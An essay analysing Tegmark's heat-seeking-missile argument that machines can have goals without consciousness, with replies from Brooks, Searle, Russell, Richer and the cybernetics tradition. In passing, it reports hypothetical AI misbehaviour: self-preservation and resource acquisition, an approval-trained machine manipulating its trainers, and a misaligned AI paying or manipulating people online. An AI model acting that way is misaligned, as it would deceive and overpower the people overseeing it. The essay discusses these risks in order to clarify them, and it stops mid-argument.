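# Tegmark's heat-seeking missile and the claim that machines can't have goals

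## What Tegmark wrote and what he was answering

The physicist Max Tegmark was responding to a common answer to warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which is that machines cannot have goals. On this view, a machine cannot want to harm anybody, so any danger must come from the people who use it. Tegmark argues that this answer rests on a confusion about the word "goal" and should reassure nobody. His example is a heat-seeking missile, a weapon that steers itself towards the heat its target gives off. A person being chased by one would still be afraid if told that machines can't have goals.

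Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he does AI research, and a co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute. The institute, founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), a short piece for the website Edge, Tegmark described its early work as bringing together AI researchers, economists and legal scholars. One question he listed was when, if ever, machines will outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks.

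### The web page and the book

The missile example appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page for general readers. Its purpose is to clear away "boring pseudo-controversies", in which people talk past each other, and make room for questions on which experts really disagree, such as whether to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Some of the myths concern when superhuman AI will arrive, some concern how controversial safety research is, and the ones relevant here concern what the risk is. Tegmark starts from a newspaper headline about Stephen Hawking and the rise of robots, which in his view muddles together worries about consciousness, evil and robots. He treats the claim that machines can't have goals as related to the worry about consciousness.

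It is unclear when the page first went up or whether anyone signed it, but the text dates from January 2015 or later, because it mentions a poll of researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico that month. Tegmark's authorship is clearer, because the page is in the first person ("I sympathize with Rodney Brooks") and nearly the same sentences appear in chapter 1 of his *Life 3.0* (2017). It is also unclear which version came first. The page gives 2045 as the poll's median guess for the arrival of human-level AI, while the book gives 2055, and either figure could be a correction of the other. The page's reading list includes the book, but somebody could have added it later.

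Both versions tell the missile story in almost the same words. Machines can "obviously" have goals, Tegmark writes, "in the narrow sense of exhibiting goal-oriented behavior", and the missile's behaviour is "most economically explained as a goal to hit a target". He argues that if a machine's goals conflict with yours and you feel threatened by it, its goals in this narrow sense are what trouble you, whether or not it is conscious. If the missile were heading for you, he says, you probably wouldn't exclaim, "I'm not worried, because machines can't have goals!"

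Tegmark makes similar points with two nearby examples. A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything, and people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam can do so without hating ants.

Tegmark returns to the missile in Chapter 7 of the book, which is about goals, with a slightly different emphasis. He points out there that the person being chased does not care whether the missile has feelings. He also says that readers who are uneasy with the word "goal" can read "purpose" instead.

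What he means by these words is in a "cheat sheet" of terms in chapter 1. Four of its entries carry the argument:

| Term | Definition in *Life 3.0* |
|---|---|
| Goal-oriented behaviour | Behaviour that is "more easily explained via its effect than via its cause" |
| Having a goal | Showing behaviour of that kind |
| Having purpose | Serving a goal, whether it is one's own or somebody or something else's |
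| Consciousness | "Subjective experience" |

Tegmark gives these definitions to make clear what he means, and writes that he is "not claiming that my definitions are better than anyone else's". He says he generally prefers broad definitions that apply to machines as well as humans.

The definition of a goal rests on whether behavior is easier to explain by its effect or by its causes. It doesn't mention desires, beliefs or feelings, which people usually associate with the word. One could explain a missile's flight by its causes, following the signal from the heat sensor to the fins and working out the airflow over them, instant by instant. Or one could explain it by its effect, saying that the missile goes wherever it must to hit the plane. The second explanation fits in a sentence, and you can use it to predict roughly what the missile will do if the pilot banks left.

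"Having purpose" is looser still, since a thing can have a purpose by serving somebody else's goals. A bridge has a purpose, though nobody would say it behaves. So Tegmark gives up very little by making the offer in chapter 7. A reader who insists that the missile only serves the goals of the air force that fired it has already granted it a purpose, as Tegmark uses the term.

### The argument in steps

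Tegmark makes his case in a single paragraph and leaves some of it unstated. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. A thing has a goal in the narrow sense if it shows goal-oriented behaviour, that is, behaviour more easily explained by its effect than by its cause.
2. A heat-seeking missile shows goal-oriented behaviour.
3. So the missile has a goal in the narrow sense.
4. The missile is not conscious.
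5. **So a thing can have a goal in the narrow sense without being conscious.**
6. What a threatened person has reason to fear is what the machine will do, and this is the same whatever the machine feels or does not feel.
7. The machine's goal in the narrow sense is a guide to what it will do.
8. **So the narrow sense of "goal" is the one that matters to the person under threat.**

Tegmark's two conclusions, in bold, need very different amounts of support. One, that a thing can have a narrow goal without being conscious, follows almost immediately from his definition and the example of a heat-seeking missile, assuming missiles feel nothing. Someone who thinks a real goal requires a mind can accept this argument and still rightly object that Tegmark has changed the subject, which he more or less admits by calling his sense of "goal" narrow.

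This is why the second conclusion matters more. It gives a reason to set aside any sense of "goal" that makes no difference to what a machine does, since that sense can't help us decide whether to be afraid of the machine. The missile is a good example because it is so simple that nobody would credit it with an inner life, yet people would still try to get out of its way.

The argument doesn't show that AI systems will have harmful goals. Tegmark's sentence about feeling threatened begins with "if". A person could agree with all eight steps and still think advanced AI is safe, for example because they expect its goals to match ours or expect it to stay too weak to matter. But they could no longer call it safe merely because machines lack goals in some richer sense.

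The argument that AI might do harm has to come from elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion page that repeats the myths text, describes two routes to harm. People may program an AI to do something devastating, as with autonomous weapons, or they may give it a useful task for which it finds a destructive method. In the page's example of the second route, a passenger asks an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". A missile that hits the plane it was fired at is an example of the first route. It does what its makers built it to do, so it cannot by itself show that an AI might pursue a useful task destructively.

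### The dispute of 2014 and 2015

Tegmark was contributing to an argument that had been going on since 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines with general intelligence far beyond the human level. Tegmark had also written an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Hawking, warning against complacency about such machines. Press coverage followed, much of it about killer robots, and so did a backlash from roboticists.

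Rodney Brooks was the most prominent of them. He had come to his company, Rethink Robotics, from iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, which Robohub ran in November 2014, he advised people to relax. He thought those who worried about malevolent AI were confusing real advances in machine learning with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". Machine learning could teach a computer to tell whether a picture contained a cat, he argued, but it did not give the computer intent, or any overarching goals or "wants". A machine would need both intent and an understanding of human motives to be evil towards humans, and Brooks expected this to take centuries. His timetable has aged badly, but it is separate from his claim about what a dangerous machine would need.

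Brooks did not quite hold the view that Tegmark calls a myth. He wrote that the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most "volition and intention" in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt rattling in the suction system, it stops exploring and circles the spot until the rattling dies down. By Tegmark's definition that is a goal, and Brooks, much like Tegmark, describes the circling by what it achieves. His complaint was that the Roomba understands so little. It doesn't know that humans or houses exist, and it treats a person as one more obstacle. The two men could agree about the Roomba, but they disagree about whether a machine also needs an intention directed at people before anyone should fear it. The clearest published denial that machines have motivations of any kind was the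 philosopher John Searle's review of Bostrom's book, also from 2014.

Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied to Brooks and others in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Edge. He wrote that people should worry about how good a machine is at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". He measured a decision's quality by its expected utility, which is how well things are likely to turn out according to a utility function that a human designer has presumably specified. He saw two difficulties. The function may not match what people value, which is very hard to define. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, because both help it with its assigned task.

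He also gave a mathematical reason, which doesn't depend on consciousness, why a small mismatch can do great damage. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, and the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them and changing them may improve the result slightly by its measure. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. The airport car's objective, for example, includes travel time but not the passenger's comfort or the traffic laws, so the car makes the passenger sick and breaks the law to save a few minutes.

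According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Russell thought it enough to have "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI would end in disaster, and did not think he had proved that it would. He proposed changing the field's aim from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.

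Bostrom's argument does not depend on AI being conscious. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, an early 2015 reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, quotes the relevant passages. Bostrom called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning that it takes no position on whether such a machine would have subjective experiences. In a footnote, he also declined to assume that the machine would have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about something. He believed a machine could have this, but thought the question was irrelevant to his book.

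The MIRI reply makes a similar point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. If you were trapped on a human-sized chessboard with Deep Blue steering a robotic knight that could crush you, you would care which outcomes it tends to bring about and how good it is at that, not whether it meets somebody's definition of a chess player. MIRI's claim about the word "goal" is weaker than Tegmark's, though. We can call the outcomes Deep Blue promotes its goals as a shorthand, or avoid the word, and Bostrom's argument is unaffected. This seems to me the safer way to put it, since the objector then has no word to dispute.

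By December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had also given the same reply. It describes the worry that a human-level machine will wipe people out as a side effect of using every available resource for its goals, without ever "waking up". The substance of Tegmark's argument was therefore already in circulation before the Puerto Rico conference, and he added a shorter and more vivid example.

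Taking the victim's point of view can also lead to a conclusion Tegmark would not want, that the victim has no more reason to care about the machine's goals than about its feelings. Russell's comment was part of a discussion of *The Myth Of AI* (2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined cheap, 3-D printed assassination drones. In one version, teenagers or terrorists send them out. In another, a self-directed AI takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier thought it made no real difference which it was, because the danger comes from the "actuator", the device that acts on the physical world, and even an "utterly random process" could be behind it. On this view, the sensible policy is to control the drones.

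Lanier is right about someone already standing in front of a drone, but wrong about the moment before, when knowing a thing's goal helps you predict how it will respond to what you do next. If you step out of the path of a drone that is flying at random, you are probably safe, whereas a heat-seeking missile will turn and follow you. Something similar holds for policy. If people take one device away from a capable system that is steering towards some outcome, it may find another. Tegmark makes this point himself a paragraph after the missile. He writes that a misaligned superhuman intelligence would need no robotic body, "merely an internet connection", since it could pay or manipulate people to act for it, which a missile cannot do.

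## The missile: whose goal is it?

A heat-seeking missile follows an aircraft using a sensor in its nose, called the seeker, which detects the infrared light that hot things give off. The brightest spot in the seeker's view is normally the exhaust of a jet engine. When that spot drifts off centre, small motors turn the seeker until the spot is centred again, so the seeker keeps pointing at the heat whichever way the missile is flying.

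Most homing missiles steer so that the aircraft stays in the same direction from them as they get closer. Sailors watch for this pattern to avoid collisions, because if another ship gets closer while staying in exactly the same direction from yours, the two ships will collide. A missile that simply flew wherever its seeker pointed would end up behind the moving aircraft, turning harder and harder to keep up.

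### How the missile homes

Engineers call the imaginary line from the missile to its target the line of sight. If this line stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the missile will hit. The rule that gets it there is proportional navigation:

**sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight**

The closing speed is how fast the gap is shrinking, and N is a number the designers choose, usually between 3 and 5. The missile gets the rotation rate from how fast its motors have to turn the seeker to keep the heat centred. A heat sensor can't measure the closing speed directly, so the designers build in an estimate.

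Suppose N is 4, the gap is closing at 600 metres per second, and the line of sight is rotating at 0.02 radians (just over one degree) per second. The missile must then accelerate sideways at 4 × 600 × 0.02 = 48 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. If the aircraft is 3 kilometres away, the missile has five seconds left, and without any correction it would miss by about 300 metres.

A little algebra shows why the correction works. Call the distance *R*, the closing speed *V*, the rotation rate *ω* and the missile's sideways acceleration *a*. If the aircraft flies straight and the closing speed stays constant, then

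*R* × (rate of change of *ω*) = 2*Vω* − *a*

With no steering, *a* is zero and the rotation speeds up, just as a passing car swings across your view fastest when it is closest. Substituting the rule *a* = *NVω* turns the right-hand side into −(*N* − 2)*Vω*, so the rotation slows toward zero whenever *N* is greater than 2. When *N* is 4, the rotation rate falls in proportion to the square of the time remaining. Halfway through the five seconds, the line is rotating at only 0.005 radians per second, and the missile needs 12 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

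The missile corrects two errors, the distance of the hot spot from the centre of the seeker's view and the rotation of the line of sight. It measures each one and acts to bring it towards zero, which engineers call feedback. A sensor, some multiplication and a set of fins are enough to explain the flight fully, and adding anger or a wish to reach the plane wouldn't improve the prediction. Missiles therefore don't need feelings to home in on a target, though this doesn't prove that they feel nothing.

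### What the flare reveals

Pilots defend against these missiles by dropping flares, which burn brightly in the infrared and fall away from the aircraft. A simple seeker steers toward the strongest source of heat, so if a flare outshines the engine, the missile follows the flare.

Tegmark says the missile has "a goal to hit a target", but this is ambiguous. The missile's builders want it to hit the aircraft. As long as the engine is the hottest thing in view, "it is trying to hit the aircraft" and "it is following the strongest heat source" predict the same path. Once the pilot drops a flare, only the second prediction comes true. If we infer a goal from behaviour, then the simple missile's goal is to reach the heat.

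One could also say that the missile still has the goal of hitting the aircraft and has mistaken the flare for it. We describe animals this way. When a duck lands beside a wooden decoy, we say that it wanted to join other ducks and was fooled. But the duck soon discovers its mistake and leaves. The simple missile can't discover its mistake, because nothing in it distinguishes an aircraft from any other source of heat. More advanced seekers have ways to tell aircraft from flares. Some compare two infrared wavelengths, because a flare and an engine give off different mixtures, and some reject a source that suddenly brightens or slows down too quickly to be a plane. "It is trying to hit the aircraft" describes those missiles better, though a more convincing decoy might still show where that description fails.

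I think this ambiguity helps Tegmark's argument rather than weakens it. The pilot survives by acting on the missile's goal in the narrow sense, the one that shows in its behaviour. The makers' goal wouldn't help, because knowing that the enemy air force wants to destroy the plane gives the pilot no reason to throw something hot out of the back of it.

### The torpedo and the clock

Scientists and philosophers had argued about a very similar weapon long before Tegmark. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as shrinking the gap between the current state and an intended one.

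Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun is similar, since it works just as well when fired at random. But they called a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful", because reaching the target is part of how it works.

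They admitted that this definition was vague, but they defined feedback more precisely. A machine has feedback, in their sense, if the margin of error between its present state and the goal controls what it does. A snake's strike at a frog has a goal but no feedback, because the strike is over too quickly for the snake to correct it. To show how feedback can go wrong, they imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until it misses altogether. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The patient's hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

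They also distinguished animals that follow a target from animals that predict where it will be. An amoeba moves towards a source, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going. A missile using proportional navigation also flies ahead of the aircraft to meet it, but it does this by keeping its line of sight to the aircraft from rotating, without working out where the aircraft will be. Behaviour that looks like foresight can therefore come from a very simple rule, so one should be careful about inferring a rich inner life from it.

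The historian Peter Galison wrote in 1994 that a skipper dodging a self-guided torpedo could be excused for saying that it was "trying" to kill him, according to a passage a reader copied out on the annotation site Hypothesis. This is nearly Tegmark's scene, with a ship in place of the plane.

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions one by one, and noted that even a motionless object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology, recounts two of his counterexamples. One is a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. Its final condition coincides exactly with another event, so by the 1943 definition it seems to have become purposeful by breaking. The other is a roulette wheel, which the 1943 paper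 had described as designed for purposelessness. It would count as purposeful if somebody added a weight to it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". According to Nahas, they accepted the weighted roulette wheel and the compass needle as purposeful, and held that one should recognise purpose "from the nature of the act", without speculating about what the acting thing is like inside.

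Their best example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a human driver. Taylor published a further rejoinder in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In it, he tied purpose to belief and desire, though he used both words loosely enough to cover beliefs a person has never consciously thought about.

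Taylor's clock is a good objection to the 1943 wording, but it doesn't work against the missile or Tegmark's definition. The hands of the broken clock stay where you move them, while a missile blown off course steers back. And the easiest explanation of why the clock stopped is a cause, a worn part, rather than the arrival of the new year. The roulette wheel is harder to dismiss, because it rolls back when you turn it away from its resting place. Anyone who identifies goals by behaviour alone has to accept that some very simple things have them, or find a reason to exclude those things.

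The car example also has a flaw, because it matters to the man on the road whether the driver is human. A human driver may take pity on him, lose their nerve, or remember that murderers go to prison, and any of these could change what the driver does. But this difference hardly counts in favour of the machine. If its only goal is to reach him, its lack of feelings leaves him one less way to escape, because he can't plead with it.

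### Borrowed goals

Many people will still feel that the missile's goal isn't really its own. The air force wanted a plane destroyed, engineers built a device to do it, and somebody fired it. On this view, the missile's goal is only borrowed from its makers or users.

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed an objection like this against Wiener and his colleagues. As Nahas explains it, Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from carrying out a purpose of one's own. When a pilot steers a ship, we say the purpose is the pilot's, even if the pilot relies on instruments, and not that it belongs to pilot and ship as one purposeful whole. In Jonas's view, replacing the pilot with an automatic steering system doesn't move the purpose into the machinery, because somebody gave the system its course. If that person was acting on orders, the purpose belongs to whoever gave the orders, and the chain ends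 only with a being that has concerns of its own. For Jonas, those concerns begin with the work every organism must keep doing to stay alive, which a torpedo doesn't do.

Jonas also thought the 1943 account couldn't make sense of failure. The patient with the shaking hand wanted a drink, so he fails by a standard that matters to him. A missile that hits a flare has failed by the air force's standard, but nothing has gone wrong for the missile. I think Jonas is right about this. Having goals in the narrow sense doesn't give the missile a stake in the outcome, and it would be a mistake to blame it or feel sorry for it.

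But the objection is about where the goal came from, and the pilot under attack needs to know what the missile will do next. A bullet and a heat-seeking missile both serve the purpose of the person who fired them. If that were the only purpose involved, the two would be alike, but the pilot should respond to them differently. Moving out of the way is enough to escape the bullet, but the missile will turn. Rosenblueth and colleagues made the same distinction when they said that the torpedo has a purpose and the gun does not.

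The missile's behaviour can also differ from what its users want. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire while the missile is in the air, and nobody built in a way to call it off, it keeps going even though the air force no longer wants the plane destroyed. If a friendly jet with a hotter engine crosses its path, the missile follows that jet instead. Its goal originally came from people, but after launch the missile steers itself whether or not anyone still has that goal.

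Tegmark's broad word "purpose" already covers borrowed goals, but he shouldn't rest his argument on it, because a bullet and a landmine also have a purpose in that sense. The missile is a good example because it corrects its course, and only "goal" in his narrow sense captures that.

### Searle and the real motive

John Searle's objection concerns motives. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (The New York Review of Books, 9 October 2014), he argues that computers have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, even Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was conscious of nothing, whereas Kasparov knew that he was playing.

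Part of Searle's case rests on a distinction that Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar, describes in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage exist only because of people's attitudes. Searle puts machine computation in the second group, and one could extend this to the missile by saying that its goal exists only because people describe it as having one. But even if the word "goal" depends on us, the missile would still turn to follow the plane if nobody were left to describe it.

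Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle's answer to the objection that only behaviour matters. Searle agrees that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly planes or drive cars, nobody need care whether it is conscious. But if people fear a superintelligence with malicious motives, he argues, the malice has to be real, and it can't be real without consciousness. He therefore concludes that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us "all by themselves" are not a real danger.

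Searle grants that a machine without malice can kill you. He can easily imagine robots that kill everyone they see because a conscious person programmed them to, and a heat-seeking missile is a limited version of such a robot, since conscious people decided what it should destroy. He denies that machines could set out to destroy us on their own, from their own beliefs and desires, and a weapon doing what its makers intended is not a counterexample to that. Tegmark's missile counts against the broader claim that we have nothing to fear from a machine without goals, which Searle doesn't make.

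Searle's argument has a different weakness, which is that it only works if the danger depends on malice. Neither Bostrom's argument nor Russell's needs malice. Hibbard says that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger lies in what a machine does. He gives the example of a machine that people train through their approval, and that learns to change them so that they approve more, which it could do without disliking anyone. Hibbard seems to me to be right about safety, though he is a little unfair to Searle in one place. He quotes a passage in which Searle calls behaviour without the right inner processes "irrelevant", but that passage is about building an artificial brain, not about safety.

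MIRI's reply to Searle cites a real case from 2012, when faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The software had no malice, and nobody at the firm had intended the result. So this kind of harm fits neither of Searle's two possibilities, the robot programmed to kill and the computer that hates us.

Searle didn't reassure O'Gorman either, though for nearly the opposite reason to Tegmark's. O'Gorman thought the greater danger was already here, in people's habit of treating computers as if they had beliefs and desires. With weapons, this habit could provide an excuse, since saying "the missile wanted to" takes attention away from whoever fired it. Tegmark's narrow sense of "goal" doesn't support that excuse. The missile's ability to steer itself explains how the plane came down, but the people who launched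 it are still responsible.

Searle needs to rule out a machine that effectively pursues an outcome nobody chose. The missile and Knight Capital's software each fit only half of that description. The missile pursues its outcome effectively, but somebody chose it. The software did something nobody intended, but it wasn't steering towards the firm's losses. Bostrom warns about a machine that would pursue an outcome no one wanted and correct its course when people got in the way. Such a machine would not need a real motive in Searle's sense, but a heat-seeking missile can't show that anyone will build one.

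## Light rays and mousetraps: is the definition too broad?

The missile is one of many things Tegmark attributes goals to in chapter 7 of *Life 3.0*. He begins with a football match, where the ball doesn't appear to have a goal because Newton's laws and the kick are the simplest explanation of its flight. The player who kicked it does appear to have one, because saying that she wants her team to score is far simpler than describing how her atoms push one another around.

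Tegmark also finds the roots of goals in the way a light ray bends and the way milk spreads through coffee. In his account, mousetraps, dishwashers and clocks have goals too, though a highway has only "goal-oriented design". If the word applies this broadly, saying that the missile has a goal may convey very little, and a reader who can't believe that light wants anything might reject the claim about the missile too.

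### The lifeguard and the light ray

Tegmark compares the light ray to a lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble farther along the beach. She runs faster than she swims, so a straight line isn't her quickest route. Suppose she stands 10 metres from the waterline, and the swimmer is 10 metres out and 20 metres along the beach. She runs at 7 metres per second and swims at 1.5.

| Where she enters the water | Running | Swimming | Total |
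|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m along (the straight line) | 2.02 s | 9.43 s | 11.45 s |
| 18.1 m along (the fastest route) | 2.95 s | 6.79 s | 9.74 s |
| 20 m along (directly opposite the swimmer) | 3.19 s | 6.67 s | 9.86 s |

At the fastest entry point, a small step further along the beach adds exactly as much running time as it saves in swimming time. This gives a simple rule. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the angles of her path on sand and in water, measured from a line at right angles to the waterline, then

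sin *θ*₁ / 7 = sin *θ*₂ / 1.5

Here the angles are about 61 and 11 degrees. Light follows the same rule, with its speeds in air and water in place of hers. It travels about three-quarters as fast in water as in air, so it bends less sharply than she does. Light takes the path of least time, which physicists call Fermat's principle.

In *Fermat's Principle of Least Time*, the physicist Michael Fowler explains how light takes the fastest path without choosing it. Light is a wave that spreads out over all possible paths. Near the fastest path, a small change of route hardly alters the travel time, so the waves arrive in step and reinforce one another. Elsewhere they arrive out of step and cancel, without anything in the light comparing routes or correcting a mistake.

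### Two ways to state a law

According to Tegmark, physicists can state all the laws of classical physics in two mathematically equivalent ways, either as the past causing the future or as nature optimising some quantity. If we ignore air resistance, the path of the football in his example also optimises a quantity, which is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight. So we can describe the ball by what it optimises, just like the player, and it is no longer obvious why only the player has a goal.

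Tegmark's definition gives him a partial answer, because it depends on which explanation is *easier*, and equivalent explanations can differ a lot in difficulty. He says that introductory courses usually leave out the optimising version because the mathematics is harder. To use it on the ball, you also have to specify where and when the ball lands, which is usually what you wanted to find out, so the ball still has no goal under his definition. The two explanations of the light ray are about equally simple, but the definition requires the optimising one to be easier, so Tegmark shouldn't give the ray a goal either.

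Tegmark seems to claim more than this, though. He writes that if nature "is trying to optimize something", it is no wonder that goal-oriented behaviour emerged, since it was in the laws of physics from the start. But the equations show only that a quantity takes an optimal value, not that anything is trying to optimize it.

Entropy, which roughly measures disorder, raises the same problem. Tegmark writes of nature's "apparent goal" of increasing it, as when cold milk and hot coffee become a uniform lukewarm mixture. He also cites the physicist Jeremy England's work on how groups of particles tend to arrange themselves to extract energy from their surroundings more efficiently. On this view, life is a subgoal of increasing entropy, because living things use up energy quickly. Sugar spilled on a kitchen floor can keep its chemical energy for years, but ants that find it will soon use that energy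 up.

This may be a good account of how goal-seeking things came to exist, but it doesn't require the milk to have a goal. The milk spreads because there are vastly more ways for it to be mixed than unmixed. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 workshop paper, keeps goals out of basic physics. It describes them as coming in degrees and emerging when a system gathers reliable information about its surroundings and uses it to keep itself going. That excludes the milk, but probably also the missile, which destroys itself when it succeeds.

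### The shot swift

In *Will AI create a new form of life?*, a commentary in the journal *Human Ethology*, the Oxford psychologist John Richer (2021) accuses Tegmark of confusing the end point of a process with an individual's goal. Tegmark describes a process by its end point when he discusses entropy. Richer says that this end point exists only in the mind of the scientist describing the process, whereas a goal is inside the organism, which corrects its deviations from the path towards it.

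His best example is a swift that darts about catching insects until somebody shoots it and it falls to the ground. We can describe the fall very simply by its direction and end point, but the dead bird isn't trying to reach the ground.

Richer also calls the lifeguard example "a naughty cheat", because Tegmark has picked the one goal that makes her path match the light's. If she wanted exercise, she might take a longer route, and the light would still bend the same way. Richer puts the mistake in logical form. Let *g* be the goal of reaching the swimmer quickly and *r* the fastest route. If *g* implies *r*, then anyone who doesn't take *r* doesn't have *g*. It doesn't follow that anything taking *r* has *g*, just as "all dogs are animals" doesn't make every animal a dog.

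Tegmark can reply that he never made this inference, because he stipulates what he means by a goal and doesn't deduce something hidden inside the light from its path. Richer must also rely on behaviour to some extent. He calls the living swift's flight "clearly goal directed", and an onlooker has little evidence of that besides the flight.

But the reply works only while Tegmark sticks to his stipulation. Once he says that nature is "trying", he claims more than the definition supports, and Richer's objection applies. The swift also shows that the definition needs care, because most people would find "it fell to the ground" an easy explanation by effect, even though the dead bird does nothing that resembles pursuit.

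### What happens when the target moves

Richer's own test, whether a thing corrects its deviations, separates these cases better than the "more easily explained" criterion does. We can apply it by moving the target and checking whether the thing corrects for the change.

Suppose that by the time the lifeguard reaches the water, a current has carried the swimmer another 10 metres along the beach. Swimming straight to him from there would take her about 10.4 seconds, while running another 9.7 metres along the waterline before swimming would take about 8.2 seconds in total. Either way, she changes course. A light ray that has just entered the water keeps going in the same direction and passes through the place where the swimmer used to be, though another ray from the same lamp may reach him.

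The living swift follows the insect, and the missile follows the plane. The dead swift falls wherever gravity takes it. **So Richer's critique defeats the light ray but not the missile.**

Richer might not accept this, since he thinks it "very misleading" to talk about aligning machines' goals with ours. He would rather say that machines should do what we want and not malfunction. That is reasonable for a mousetrap. But a missile that follows a friendly jet isn't doing what its users want, and it hasn't malfunctioned either, because every part is working as designed.

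The moving-target test is still fairly generous, since a compass needle passes it by following a magnet that you carry around it.

### Mousetraps, clocks and Dennett

The household devices are weaker examples of machines with goals than the missile is. If the mouse steps aside, a mousetrap doesn't follow it. Tegmark points out that the trap may mistake your bare toes for a mouse, and uses this to show how hard it is to align a machine's goals with ours. But saying that the trap snaps when something presses on it is as simple as any explanation that mentions mice, and it also explains why the trap snaps on toes.

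An ordinary clock doesn't meet the definition either, as Rosenblueth and his colleagues had already seen. A radio-controlled clock is a better candidate for having a goal, because it goes back to the right time if you push its hands to the wrong hour. Some dishwashers meet the definition because they measure how cloudy the water is and keep washing until it clears, but those that run a fixed programme don't.

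The mousetrap fits better in the category Tegmark uses for a highway. A highway "merely sits there", but the easiest way to explain why it exists is that somebody designed it for a purpose. The same is true of the trap. Tegmark sometimes conflates explaining why a thing exists with explaining what it does. His table of "goal-oriented entities" on Earth, for example, lists 100 billion tons of concrete alongside 400 billion tons of bacteria. Richer says that attributing goals to such things, even in a weak sense, is "just plain wrong", because they only serve human purposes. He is right about the concrete, but the missile argument doesn't depend on concrete having goals.

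The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives a clearer way to sort these cases. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- **The physical stance.** You use the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long.
- **The design stance.** You assume that the thing will do what its designers meant it to do. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, you have to go back to physics.
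- **The intentional stance.** You treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

The design stance is enough for the mousetrap and the ordinary clock. For a chess computer, the intentional stance is much more useful, because few people could follow its program, but anyone who knows chess can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

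Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance really has beliefs. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as saying that some computers qualify, conscious or not, because we can predict them "most efficiently" from this stance. This criterion is very close to Tegmark's definition.

Dennett's definition has a similar problem. He applies the intentional strategy, which predicts a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires, to clams, apple trees, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Dennett's requirement that the strategy predict behavior "voluminously" helps narrow the definition, because the strategy gives only one useful prediction about lightning but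 a new one about a chess computer in every position.

### Putting a number on it

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways, as a "device" that follows a mechanical rule and as an "agent" that pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. Then they work out how well each description predicts what the system did. If you start out with no preference between the two, then

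**probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)**

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is pursuing one of a list of goals, and D is its probability if the system is following one of a list of mechanical rules.

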